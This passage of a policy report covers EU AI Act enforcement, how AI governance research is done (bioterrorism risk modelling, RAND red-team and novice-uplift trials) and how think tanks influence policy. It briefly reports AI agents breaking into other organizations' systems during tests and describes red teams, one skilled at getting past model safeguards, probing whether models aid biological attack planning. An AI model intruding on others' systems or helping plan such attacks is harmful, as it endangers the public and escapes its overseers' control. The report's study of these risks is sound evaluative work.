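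The code's drafters faced no lasting ban on working for AI developers. By November 2025, Rajkumar was working on international policy for Anthropic, according to the speaker list for a GovAI event.

### Who wanted to delay the Act?

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to pause the Act for two years. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause. In November the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards for complying with them were late.

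More than 100 civil society groups opposed the wider package that contained the delay, which they saw as a retreat from fundamental rights. The delay meant people would wait longer for protection from unfair software in hiring, schools and policing. The argument for waiting was also strong, since a company can't easily follow a rule before it knows what the rule requires. Parliament's committees objected to the part of the proposal that tied the new deadline to a later Commission decision. They voted 101 to 9 for fixed dates, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* (2026).

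The first attempt at a deal failed over machinery and medical devices, but negotiators agreed on May 7, 2026. Most high-risk rules will now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. Legislators also banned AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. They did not change the general-purpose rules (Heuking, 2026). The delay therefore set back rights groups much more than the safety institutes, whose main achievement in the Act took effect on schedule.

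### The first enforcement cases

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, test their models, restrict sales and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 people when those powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). LawAI pointed out that the AI Office's annual budget is smaller than the €190 million that Meta reportedly offered one researcher.

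Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after agents based on their models broke into other organizations' systems during tests. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found the documents insufficient. In November the Commission said it was asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

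In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank that also works in Brussels, called on the Commission to follow up with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. They also want officials to be able to check developers' claims about computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

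The Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The main legal question in these cases, which more staff wouldn't settle, is whether that exemption covers the break-ins. Some lawyers argue that it does. The opposing view is that developers must manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, and that a test stops being internal once an agent attacks somebody else's computers. If the exemption applies, the EU would have to amend the Act to cover this kind of accident.

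## How is AI governance research done, and how reliable is it?

The EU's strictest duties for AI models apply to those that pose "systemic risk", but no model has yet caused a disaster on the scale the phrase suggests. So researchers who advise officials on such risks can't count past cases the way road-safety researchers count crashes. Instead, they survey experts, make forecasts, model possible disasters, interpret laws, search public records, run war games and, increasingly, do experiments.

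### The main methods

Expert surveys are a quick way to learn what informed people believe. For example, when GovAI researchers asked experts about risk thresholds for advanced AI, most agreed that several parties should help set them. But people who care about a subject are more likely to answer, and experts who have read the same papers may make the same mistakes.

Forecasters attach numbers and dates to their beliefs so that others can check them later, though forecasts about once-in-a-century disasters are harder to check. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a tournament in which 170 people debated 59 questions about threats to humanity. Half were specialists and half were "superforecasters", people with a good record on short-term questions, and the two groups disagreed substantially. Experts can also be badly wrong about timing. In a later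 project, GovAI found that language models had already crossed thresholds that experts had not expected them to reach until after 2030.

Legal analysts work out what a law's wording requires, for example whether the AI Act obliges companies to label what AI agents do. Until a court rules, their answer is an informed prediction. Public records, such as the Chinese military contracts that CSET studied, show what organizations did but leave out what they keep secret.

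War games show how officials might behave in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten RAND exercises in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts dealt with a pandemic from an AI-generated virus. Such a game can expose gaps in a government's plans, but it can't show that the crisis is likely, because the designers chose it. NTI, a nonprofit, ran an exercise in which senior leaders faced a fictional pandemic that extremists had engineered with AI. The key takeaway of its report, *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, was that such misuse is "a plausible near-term risk", which may be true but can't be inferred from the exercise.

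In a controlled experiment, researchers randomly choose who gets an AI system and compare them with those who don't. This is the best way to find out what AI changes, and it replaces guesses like the GPT-4 estimates in the Tony Blair Institute's study. But experiments are slow and expensive, and for dangerous subjects researchers have to use a safer substitute for the real task.

Researchers build a threat model by dividing a possible disaster into steps and estimating how likely each one is. This makes their assumptions visible, but a mistake at any step carries through to the final estimate.

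### A model of AI and bioterrorism

AI companies test whether their models can help people with dangerous biology, but a test score doesn't show how many people might die. In the GovAI report *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) tried to connect test scores to possible deaths. The report covers only the threat of an individual or very small group starting an epidemic with a virus.

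The model multiplies six numbers:

- how many people have the necessary education and money
- what share of them could do the laboratory work
- what share of those would also succeed outside the laboratory
- what share would try in a given year
- how likely an attack is to become an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people
- how many people such an epidemic would kill

Righetti then imagines an AI system that passes two tests. In a randomized trial, it raises the share of science graduates who can do the laboratory work by ten percentage points. It also helps graduates write attack plans that expert judges rate as satisfactory. Without new safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti puts the cost of the 12,000 extra deaths at about $100 billion, using a US government value for a human life.

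This result depends heavily on the number of deaths per epidemic. The headline figures of 12,000 deaths and a 0.85-percentage-point increase in the chance of an epidemic imply that an average epidemic would kill about 1.4 million people (12,000 / 0.0085). But Righetti's central estimate is 2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. The table keeps the 0.85-point increase and changes only the death toll per epidemic.

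| Deaths per epidemic | Source of the figure | Extra expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Bottom of Righetti's range | 850 |
| 400,000 | Lowest average from past epidemics and forecasts, without the very largest events | 3,400 |
| 1.1 million | Highest average without the very largest events | 9,400 |
| 1.4 million | Implied by the headline figures | 12,000 |
| 2.5 million | Righetti's central estimate | 21,000 |
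| 4.5 million | Top of the usual averages with the largest events | 38,000 |
| 10 million | Top of Righetti's range | 85,000 |

The gap between 1.4 million and 2.5 million probably comes from mixing two kinds of average. Righetti ran the calculation 100,000 times with values drawn from each range, and the headline totals are medians, the middle results of those runs. "Expected deaths" normally refers to the mean, which a few enormous epidemics raise far above the median. A rough calculation from the published range puts the mean for the AI scenario at 60,000 to 80,000 deaths a year. The choice of average therefore matters a lot, but the mean isn't a better estimate, because it depends even more on how likely the very worst epidemics are.

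The increase in the yearly chance also depends on more than the two tests. Multiplying Righetti's central estimates gives about 0.16% before and 1.1% after, close to the headline figures. If the only change is that more science graduates can do the laboratory work, the 1.1% falls to about 0.5%. The rest comes from assuming that AI would also help other people in the laboratory and that twice as many people without biology doctorates would try. Laboratory trials can't measure how many people would want to attack. Without that doubling, the chance would be about 0.7%.

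### What the reviewers concluded

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. Righetti calls this similar to the original result, which is fair given the uncertainty, although the increase in deaths is only half as large as in the original. Among the six experts alone, expected deaths rose from 5,000 to 7,000, with estimates of the second figure ranging from 500 to 550,000.

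The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning before they answered. Some reviewers also gave ranges for the same number that didn't overlap. Three declined to assume that AI would make more people try an attack, and one of them called the idea "too speculative". Another reviewer doubted that AI could solve a lone attacker's technical problems at all.

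The model is most useful for identifying which assumption people disagree about. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that biological attacks are extremely rare, even though American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and related subjects every year. This is an argument about how many people would attempt an attack. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak, argues that a lack of laboratory experience is a weak safeguard. That argument is about how many people could succeed, so the two could both be right.

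### RAND's red-team experiment

A red team plays the part of an attacker. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a study in which red teams of three planned a fictional attack over up to seven weeks, working at most 80 hours per person. The 12 main teams were split evenly across four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two language models from summer 2023. Four biologists and four security experts scored the plans from 1 to 9, discussed them for two days and then gave final scores.

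Teams with AI scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams without it, but a difference at least this large would occur about 64% of the time even if AI had no effect (p = 0.64). No team produced a workable plan. Mouton and colleagues concluded that these models could not help plan a biological attack.

Twelve teams are too few to show that AI had no effect. The published figures are consistent with anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. Even a gain of 0.8 would have left the average plan far from satisfactory, so this is reasonable evidence against a large benefit, but it can't rule out a small one. Differences between the teams' members seemed to matter more than access to AI. One of the models also refused many detailed questions, so the result can't be extended to a model without safeguards.

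RAND used three extra teams to test the effect of different backgrounds. One of them, whose members were good at getting around a model's safeguards, had the highest score of all 15 teams. RAND attributed this to the team's careful reading of academic papers. Only four judges scored the team's plan, and it did not go through the group discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

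Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating RAND's findings as conclusive. RAND itself had said that models were improving quickly and that it had not measured how far they were from being useful to an attacker.

### How later work changed the picture

RAND published nearly the opposite conclusion less than two years later. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, held conversations with three models from 2024 and judged their guidance on recreating a virus accurate. They argued that earlier safety assessments had given too much weight to "tacit knowledge", the skill people gain only through practice. Conversations can show what answers an expert can get from a model, but not whether a novice could use those answers or would do worse with a search engine.

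In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026), the nonprofit Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks, participants attempted laboratory tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus. Among those with AI, 5.2% finished the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

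People with AI did get further, however. More of them completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and a combined analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the whole sequence that the trial can't quite rule out an increase of ten percentage points, the threshold for alarm in Righetti's model.

Tests on a computer show larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. Answering questions about biology is evidently much easier than doing it, and a policymaker who saw only one of these studies would be misled.

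In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans give another reason for the poor laboratory results. Their team from RAND and the nonprofit SecureBio read the conversations from Active Site's trial and found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice. The 2026 models they tested gave more accurate advice. Inexperience was therefore not the only obstacle, and part of what held novices back in 2025 may no longer apply. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), also at RAND, found that AI agents could begin to operate specialized biology software, which could also reduce the expertise a person needs.

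RAND's 2024 result describes only what the models of 2023 could do. Only a new trial could show how many novices would succeed with today's models. Novices may also be the wrong people to study. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*.

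### Which checks catch errors?

RAND has had written research standards since 1997. Its *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* covers rigor, transparency, independence and the range of views researchers consider. Reviewers apply the standards when a project starts, while it is under way and before publication. The early reviews are probably the most valuable, because researchers can still change a bad design.

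Published reports still contain simple arithmetic mistakes. The 2024 red-team report gives 36 biological attacks out of 209,706 terrorist attacks as "0.0001 percent". The correct figure is about 0.017%, more than 150 times as high. The mistake doesn't affect the experiment.

GovAI had outside experts review the bioterrorism model without knowing who wrote it, in addition to the 11 people who gave estimates. Even so, its tables label one number as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", but the totals are correct only if it is the share who would succeed. For two of the model's three groups, the summary also gives that number as 33%, while the main text gives 26%.

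Journal and conference review takes longer. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* appeared in December 2024 as a preprint, a paper that researchers post online before formal review. It concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk and that most studies of the subject were speculative or had weak methods. Reviewers may have improved the paper, but its claim about current models was six months old when the conference version, Peppin (2025), came out. Brent and McKelvey posted their preprint in June 2025. RAND's version, published on December 31, still covered only models from 2024.

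Preprints avoid the delay of peer review but leave the checking to readers. The preprint on computer-based tasks describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference. Accuracy rose from 5% to 17%, which is about 3.4 times as high. Informal comments can correct such errors within days if somebody takes the trouble. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, publicized RAND's null result partly because its writer had earlier shared claims that pointed the other way.

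The best safeguards in these studies were decisions the researchers made before they knew the results. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure of success in advance, so they had to report that AI made no significant difference to it, and they disclosed that they had not planned the more favorable combined analysis. They also kept the participants' conversations, which allowed Rodriguez and colleagues to test the explanation for the result. Formal review before publication catches some errors of reasoning, but it can add months, and reviewers rarely repeat the calculations, so wrong numbers can remain.

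### Faults that recur

Researchers often have to choose between checking their work and publishing while it still matters. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reported that experts at its meeting on AI and biology repeatedly complained that testing lags behind the models. Speed may explain some of the field's arithmetic errors, such as the miscalculated increase in CSET's contract study, but it doesn't excuse them, because checking a percentage takes a minute.

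Findings can also be out of date by the time they are published. RAND used models from summer 2023 in its experiment and published the results in January 2024. Active Site finished its trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Readers who see "current models" in a title or summary should check which models were used.

Independent confirmation is hard to find because there are so few specialists. Righetti is a senior author of the Active Site trial, and three of the trial's other authors helped with the bioterrorism report. The report takes its test for attack plans from RAND's red-team study. One of its 11 reviewers, Rocco Casagrande, owned the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, whose earlier report was a source for the model's estimate of how often an attack would become an epidemic. None of this is improper, since few people understand both AI and biological weapons,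 and Righetti deliberately recruited reviewers with different views. But when the same people supply the evidence, build the model and review it, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Shared funders could make the problem worse.

Recommendations and headline conclusions tend to be firmer than the evidence. RAND's key findings in 2024, based on 12 main teams, suggested that language models did not substantially increase the risk of attack planning. Brent and McKelvey wrote that their conversations "demonstrate" that models can already guide people in making biological weapons. Righetti argues more carefully that a model passing the two tests would justify specific safeguards but not an overreaction. The call for some safeguards is fairly well supported, because most of the death tolls in the table imply thousands of extra expected deaths a year. The comparison with OpenAI's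 definition of "severe harm" is weaker. The report's summary gives OpenAI's financial threshold as $100 billion, which the estimate just reaches, but the report later quotes the definition as "hundreds of billions".

### Proposed remedies

GovAI researchers have proposed a reporting standard, STREAM, for what AI companies should disclose about their tests of models' chemical and biological abilities. Better disclosure would let outsiders judge whether a test supports a company's conclusion, but it wouldn't improve a poor test. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) recommends that regulators go further and require developers to report how much their models could help an attacker.

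Larger experiments help too. RAND's study had 45 participants in 15 teams, and Active Site's trial had more than three times as many participants. Full trials are too slow to repeat for every new model, so companies will probably rely on computer-based tests between trials. The two methods gave very different results in 2026, which suggests that somebody needs to keep comparing the computer-based tests with laboratory work.

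Conditional findings also last longer. Righetti's model describes what would follow if an AI system passed certain tests, so the release of a new system doesn't make it obsolete, and readers can put their own estimates into a public online calculator. Someone still has to run the tests, though, which can be slow. Active Site's trial took eight weeks, and its results came out almost six months later.

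## How does research reach legislators and officials?

A congressional aide who has to explain a bill the same day can't wait months for a laboratory trial. The aide probably covers several other subjects and may know little about AI. Think tanks gain much of their influence by giving aides in this position an explanation they trust and wording they can use immediately.

In a 2016 survey, 81% of senior congressional staff said that access to good nonpartisan expertise was very important, but only 24% were very satisfied with what they had (Kornberg and Kinsella, 2023, *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress*). There are signs of improvement since then. *State of the Congress 2024* (Goldschmidt, 2024) reports on a survey of senior staff that the Congressional Management Foundation ran in late 2023. The share who were very satisfied with the expertise available inside Congress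 was 20 percentage points higher than a year earlier, though 81% felt overwhelmed by their jobs. Only 138 of the more than 2,700 staff invited replied, so both results could partly reflect who had the time or motivation to answer.

Part of the shortage goes back to the 1990s, when Congress closed its technology assessment office and, according to First Branch Forecast's *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*, cut the staff of GAO and CRS by more than 20%. Anecdotes also suggest that Speaker Newt Gingrich considered abolishing CRS on the theory that partisan think tanks could do its work. In *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, an interviewee recalled that after similar cuts in California, the "people who were subject matter experts were the lobbyists now".

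### Why prepared proposals win

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why some ideas become policy and others do not. He described three "streams" of activity that run largely independently. In the problem stream, issues compete for officials' attention. In the policy stream, people inside and outside government develop proposals, whether or not anybody wants them yet. The politics stream includes elections, pressure from interest groups and changes in the public mood.

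Sometimes a "policy window" opens, when a problem, a proposal and political conditions can come together. A "policy entrepreneur", meaning someone who has put time and money into a proposal, can then present it as the answer to the problem people are discussing. The window may close within weeks, while a good study can take a year. Researchers who start after a crisis begins often finish too late, so officials choose among proposals that already exist. The Future of Life Institute, for example, had drafted wording on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT made the subject urgent in Brussels.

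A prepared proposal can still fail. Adam Thierer's moratorium on state AI laws had a sympathetic committee chairman and a place in a fast-moving budget bill, but the Senate removed it. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, describes a later version of Kingdon's model that fits this case better because it has two policy windows. In the first, a problem and a solution come together in a proposal. In the second, supporters try to get the proposal adopted, and party numbers or procedural rules can stop them. Think tanks can help more with the first than the second because they can't supply votes.

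Kingdon's model is popular but hard to test. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis count more than 30,000 citations of his book, but acknowledge criticism that researchers don't define or measure its concepts consistently. A window is easy to identify after a law has passed. Signé also cites an argument that large technology companies don't need to wait for a window, because they can influence all three streams at once through lobbying, research funding and control of digital infrastructure. The phone calls that led Trump to cancel his testing order in May 2026 suggest that these companies can also close a window.

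### What staff use and trust

Congressional staff read a lot of research, but mostly after their office has taken a position. For *Science communication in Congress* (2023), Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues interviewed 58 staff who worked on energy, natural resources and science between 2017 and 2019. Staff used science to defend an existing position 73% of the time and to form a new one 19% of the time, according to Faunalytics' summary of the study, *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool*. Research in the 1980s found a similar pattern in congressional committees.

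Lack of time was a problem for 94% of staff when their office was still deciding on a position, and for 67% when it already had one. One likely reason is that advocacy groups readily supply evidence for established positions. A think tank may therefore have most influence on subjects where few members have taken a position, but staff working on those subjects need more help finding and understanding the research. These figures concern energy and the environment, which are unusually polarized subjects, so the figures for AI could be different.

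Staff say they trust think tanks, though less than Congress's own analysts. *Surround Sound* (2019), a Public Affairs Council survey of 87 congressional staff and 86 federal employees, found that 79% trusted think tanks as a source of policy information, compared with 90% for the Government Accountability Office, 88% for the Congressional Research Service and 61% for lobbyists. Among the congressional staff, 81% called reports from prominent think tanks influential, about the same share as for visits from constituents. The results suggest that staff take think tanks seriously. But most of the methods in the survey scored above 70%, and its margin of error was seven percentage points, so it doesn't show that reports are as effective as constituent visits.

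Trust in researchers also varies by party. In a survey of 3,500 political elites and public servants, 96% of Democratic elites trusted scientists completely or partly to provide unbiased knowledge, compared with 63.7% of Republicans, according to Digital Journal. The two sides also rely on different research. *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026) found that only 7.4% of the papers in its think-tank data had been cited by think tanks on both sides. The figure would have been 15.6% if politics had made no difference to who cited what.

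Policymakers now get information from AI systems too. In a Penta Group survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, 27% said AI informed their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026). That put AI level with experts and web searches. A report that few officials open may still reach them through a chatbot's answer, perhaps without the think tank's name or caveats.

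### Private and public channels

In a private briefing, a researcher can answer an official's specific questions, and the official can admit to not understanding something. However, nobody else can check the advice. In 2025, CSET briefed congressional staff, national-security agencies and a national commission on biotechnology. CSET says its findings directly informed the commission's final recommendations, but outsiders have little other evidence of how much difference the briefings made.

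Some experimental evidence suggests that personal contact works. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* describes a program that matches researchers with congressional offices. A pilot with ten offices produced 79 requests for briefs, speakers and other help on policies for children and young people. A later randomized trial found that the program affected how policymakers used research in legislation. This is better evidence than a think tank's own list of successes, but the trial didn't test whether the resulting laws were better. The findings also may not apply to AI policy, because AI companies have much more at stake than most groups involved in child policy.

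Closed roundtables, such as CSET's 2025 workshop on automating AI research, let company staff and critics speak more freely than they would in public. But the organizers choose who attends, and readers of an anonymous summary can't judge which participants might have had a reason to slant what they said.

Testimony at a hearing is public, and members of both parties can question the witness. It also puts evidence on the record and gives reporters something to quote. In 2025 Helen Toner of CSET testified to a House subcommittee about trade secrets in AI, and her colleague William Hannas told a Senate committee how China acquires foreign technology. But committees often choose witnesses to support a case they already want to make, so an invitation is weak evidence that a think tank changed anyone's mind.

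Draft legislative text saves staff the most work, because turning an idea into law means defining its terms and deciding who enforces it. But once a committee adopts the idea, its author loses control of it, as Thierer did with the moratorium. A definition in the draft can also contain a policy choice that a busy aide might not notice.

Public data tools let users look for their own answers. Someone who distrusts CSET's recommendations on China can still use its Supply Chain Explorer to see who makes a particular chipmaking tool. CSET presented an update of the Explorer to more than 150 policy experts in 2025. These tools are expensive to maintain, and legislators still have to work out what to do with the data.

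Press coverage reaches people who would never read a report. IAPS's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) counts more than 40 media features, and the institute's chief strategy officer discussed artificial general intelligence on *The Daily Show*. Publicity may help some subjects more than others. Signé cites research finding that social media discussion of AI influenced Congress's agenda when it concerned the economy, but not when it concerned ethics. Press coverage also tends to omit a study's qualifications, as it did with CSET's work on Chinese military contracts.

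AI companies can act on direct advice without a law. But a company can adopt only the parts it likes, as Google did with RAND's security levels, and can later change its policy without asking anyone.

### One response to the White House

Any organization can answer an official request for comment, even if it knows nobody in government. In early 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked what its AI Action Plan should contain. On March 14, IAPS emailed its 14-page *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), which had three goals: building trust in American AI, keeping advanced chips from adversaries, and preparing for changes in what AI can do.

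Most of its recommendations name an agency and a task. The table gives some examples.

| Who would act | What IAPS wanted |
|---|---|
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Standards for protecting model weights, equivalent to RAND's SL4 and SL5; a feasibility study of checking where chips are; a home for a new AI center |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Export controls on Nvidia's H20 chip; rewards for whistleblowers, paid for by fines on violators |
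| Director of National Intelligence | Maps of chip-smuggling networks; an assessment of adversaries' AI |
| White House | A council that could quickly bring experts together when a new AI threat appeared |

The location check would time a chip's reply to a signal from a computer in a known place. Because signals can't travel faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and that computer. IAPS asked only for a feasibility study, a cheap first step that an official could approve without accepting the whole idea.

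IAPS adapted its case to the new Trump administration. It quoted Trump's aim of "global AI dominance" and said it shared his vision of AI as an opportunity. The Biden administration had created the US AI Safety Institute, so IAPS focused on the work it wanted done, such as testing models and developing standards, and said the government could restructure, move or replace the institute. Officials could then keep the work without defending their predecessors' institution. When an organization tailors its case this way, readers may be unable to tell which arguments it finds convincing and which it includes to please its audience.

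Outsiders can't easily tell how closely officials read such responses. An agency that proposes a regulation generally has to answer significant comments, and a court may reject the rule if it doesn't, but a request for ideas creates no such duty. Dean Ball, the plan's main staff drafter, didn't join the White House until April, after IAPS had sent its response. Drafters with many responses to read would probably find a named agency and a specific task easier to use than a general argument, but that is a guess about how they worked.

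The response allowed the government to reuse its contents without attribution, which makes copying easier but influence harder to prove. IAPS says the finished plan reflected its recommendations on location verification and research priorities. It also met policymakers during the year and held an expert panel the day after the plan came out. Its proposal for whistleblowers also reached Congress, where IAPS says a bill called Stop Stealing our Chips used its research.

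### Sending people instead of papers

A think tank can also lend the government a researcher. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows temporary assignments between federal agencies and universities, state governments, federally funded research centers and some other nonprofits, which a federal agency must certify. An assignment lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it for two more, according to the Office of Personnel Management's guidance, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*.

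The agency and the home organization negotiate how to split the cost, and the agency may cover all, some or none of it. Under the guidance, whichever side benefits more should normally pay the larger share. Researchers on "detail" remain employees of the home organization for most purposes, while those with a temporary appointment become federal employees until it ends.

A written agreement between the two organizations covers the researcher's duties and supervision. The researcher may lead a project and assign work to federal staff, but may not rate their performance or discipline them. GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) found the earlier guidance on this unclear.

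Federal ethics laws apply during the assignment. Researchers may not take part in matters in which they or their home organization have a financial interest, represent others in dealings with the government, or disclose confidential information. These rules address financial conflicts better than they address existing policy views. A researcher whose think tank has spent years arguing for chip controls may have no financial interest in them but will still arrive with a view, which may be why the agency wanted that researcher.

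Ben Buchanan went from Georgetown University to the Biden White House on a secondment, but such assignments are uncommon across government. GAO found that outsiders on these assignments made up less than 1% of civilian staff at four large agencies in each year from 2016 to 2020. The government's personnel office had no complete count, so its records can't be used to determine how many AI researchers have entered government this way.

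Research also reaches legislators and officials through fellowships. TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with expertise in AI and other technologies in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Offices get specialists they might not be able to afford, but critics object when donors pay for people who advise on laws the donors care about.

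Akerlof and colleagues also surveyed 68 scientists and engineers in two older congressional fellowships. These fellows had less trouble finding and understanding research than other staff, but they used it in nearly the same way, with 68% of their use supporting positions the office already held. Fifty-eight percent said that other considerations outweighed the science. The researchers had expected fellows to use more science in forming new positions. *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking* (2024) attributes the result to the structure and culture of Congress. AI fellows may have more room to shape policy because many offices are still forming their positions, but the same pressures apply to them.

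A permanent hire can have more influence than a fellow because they may stay long enough to carry a policy through. The personnel office tells agencies not to offer permanent jobs to people on its exchange program, so think-tank researchers who want to stay in government generally have to be hired another way. Once hired, they answer to elected officials or senior civil servants and may have to argue against their former colleagues' proposals.

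## Which policies did think tanks change, and how can anyone tell?

When a government does what a think tank recommended, the think tank has a success to report, but it may not have caused that success. Officials have ideas of their own, and several organizations often recommend the same AI policy at about the same time. Four tests help to separate influence from coincidence:

- Timing: the proposal came before officials settled on the policy.
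- Distinctive details: the proposal and the policy share a number, mechanism or definition that two authors would be unlikely to choose separately.
- Access: there is evidence that the officials involved had the proposal.
- Counterfactual: the policy was unlikely without it.

The counterfactual test matters most and is the hardest to apply, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the research. Suppose a measure has a 60% chance of passing, and a think tank's report raises that to 75%. If the measure passes, the think tank may claim it as a victory, even though the report added only 15 percentage points to its chances. The report added just as much if the measure fails, but in that case the think tank probably won't tell donors about it.

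The test can also understate a think tank's influence. Suppose two institutes send a committee the same clause, and one copy would have been enough. Removing either institute changes nothing, so neither seems to matter, but the clause would not exist if neither had sent it. Research can also change what a policy says without changing whether it is adopted, so the two effects need to be assessed separately.

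### The October 2022 chip controls

CSET easily passes the timing test for the October 2022 controls on selling China advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States and Its Allies*, published in December 2019, CSET researcher Saif Khan argued for joint controls on chipmaking equipment by the few countries that produce it. Khan and two colleagues published a step-by-step study of the chip supply chain in January 2021. *Silicon Twist*, a CSET paper from June 2022, identified 97 AI chips in the Chinese military's purchase records and found that American companies had designed nearly all of them.

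CSET also passes the access test, because some of its researchers had become officials. Jason Matheny, its founder, held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Matheny brought in Ben Buchanan on secondment from CSET, where he directed the project on AI and cybersecurity. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it monthly. The news site Semafor called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the chip controls. Khan also joined the staff of the National Security Council, where Tarun Chhabra, another former CSET fellow, ran technology policy.

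These moves make it hard to separate the influence of CSET's papers from that of its people. Buchanan told the Examiner that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". If he already favored chip controls before he joined CSET, its main contribution may have been to give him time to study the subject and a reputation that made officials want to hire him. CSET would still have influenced policy, but not through any particular paper.

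The October 2022 rule only partly matches Khan's papers. The papers focus mainly on chipmaking equipment and on acting together with the Netherlands and Japan, which make much of it. The rule covered equipment, but it also restricted chip exports, and the United States acted alone at first. The two allies announced their own restrictions the following year.

There were also strong rival causes. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from supplying chips for Chinese supercomputers that it linked to nuclear weapons research. Under pressure from the first Trump administration, the Dutch government kept ASML from shipping its most advanced chipmaking machines to China. In 2020 the Commerce Department stopped foreign factories that used American tools from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei, and then restricted sales to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. Officials had been using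 chip restrictions against Chinese technology companies and laboratories for years, and each step made the next one easier to propose. In September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said publicly that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in some technologies.

CSET may have had some of its influence through the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission urged the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to refuse China licenses for the most important chipmaking machines. Matheny was one of the commissioners, and CSET lists the commission among the bodies that cited its research. An evaluator would therefore give CSET too little credit by treating the commission as another rival cause, and too much by treating it as a separate endorsement of CSET's ideas.

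The United States would probably have tightened its chip controls by about 2022 regardless of what CSET published, but CSET probably had more influence on how the controls were designed. To write a rule like this, officials have to know which machines China can't buy elsewhere and which chips developers need for large models, and CSET had spent three years finding out. A badly aimed rule might have cost American companies sales without slowing China much.

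Some accounts of the case also confuse the 2022 controls on China with the AI diffusion rule. The Washington Examiner wrote that the Trump administration "ultimately rescinded the rule restricting chip exports", but the rule it rescinded, in May 2025, was the diffusion rule. The Biden administration had issued that rule in January 2025, and it would have limited how many advanced chips most of the world could buy. The 2022 controls remained in force, although officials have since loosened them. In December 2025, for example, the Trump administration said it would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to IAPS.

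### The reporting rule in Biden's 2023 order

The reporting rule in Biden's October 2023 order applied to training runs of more than 10^26 operations. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives presidents some power over private industry.

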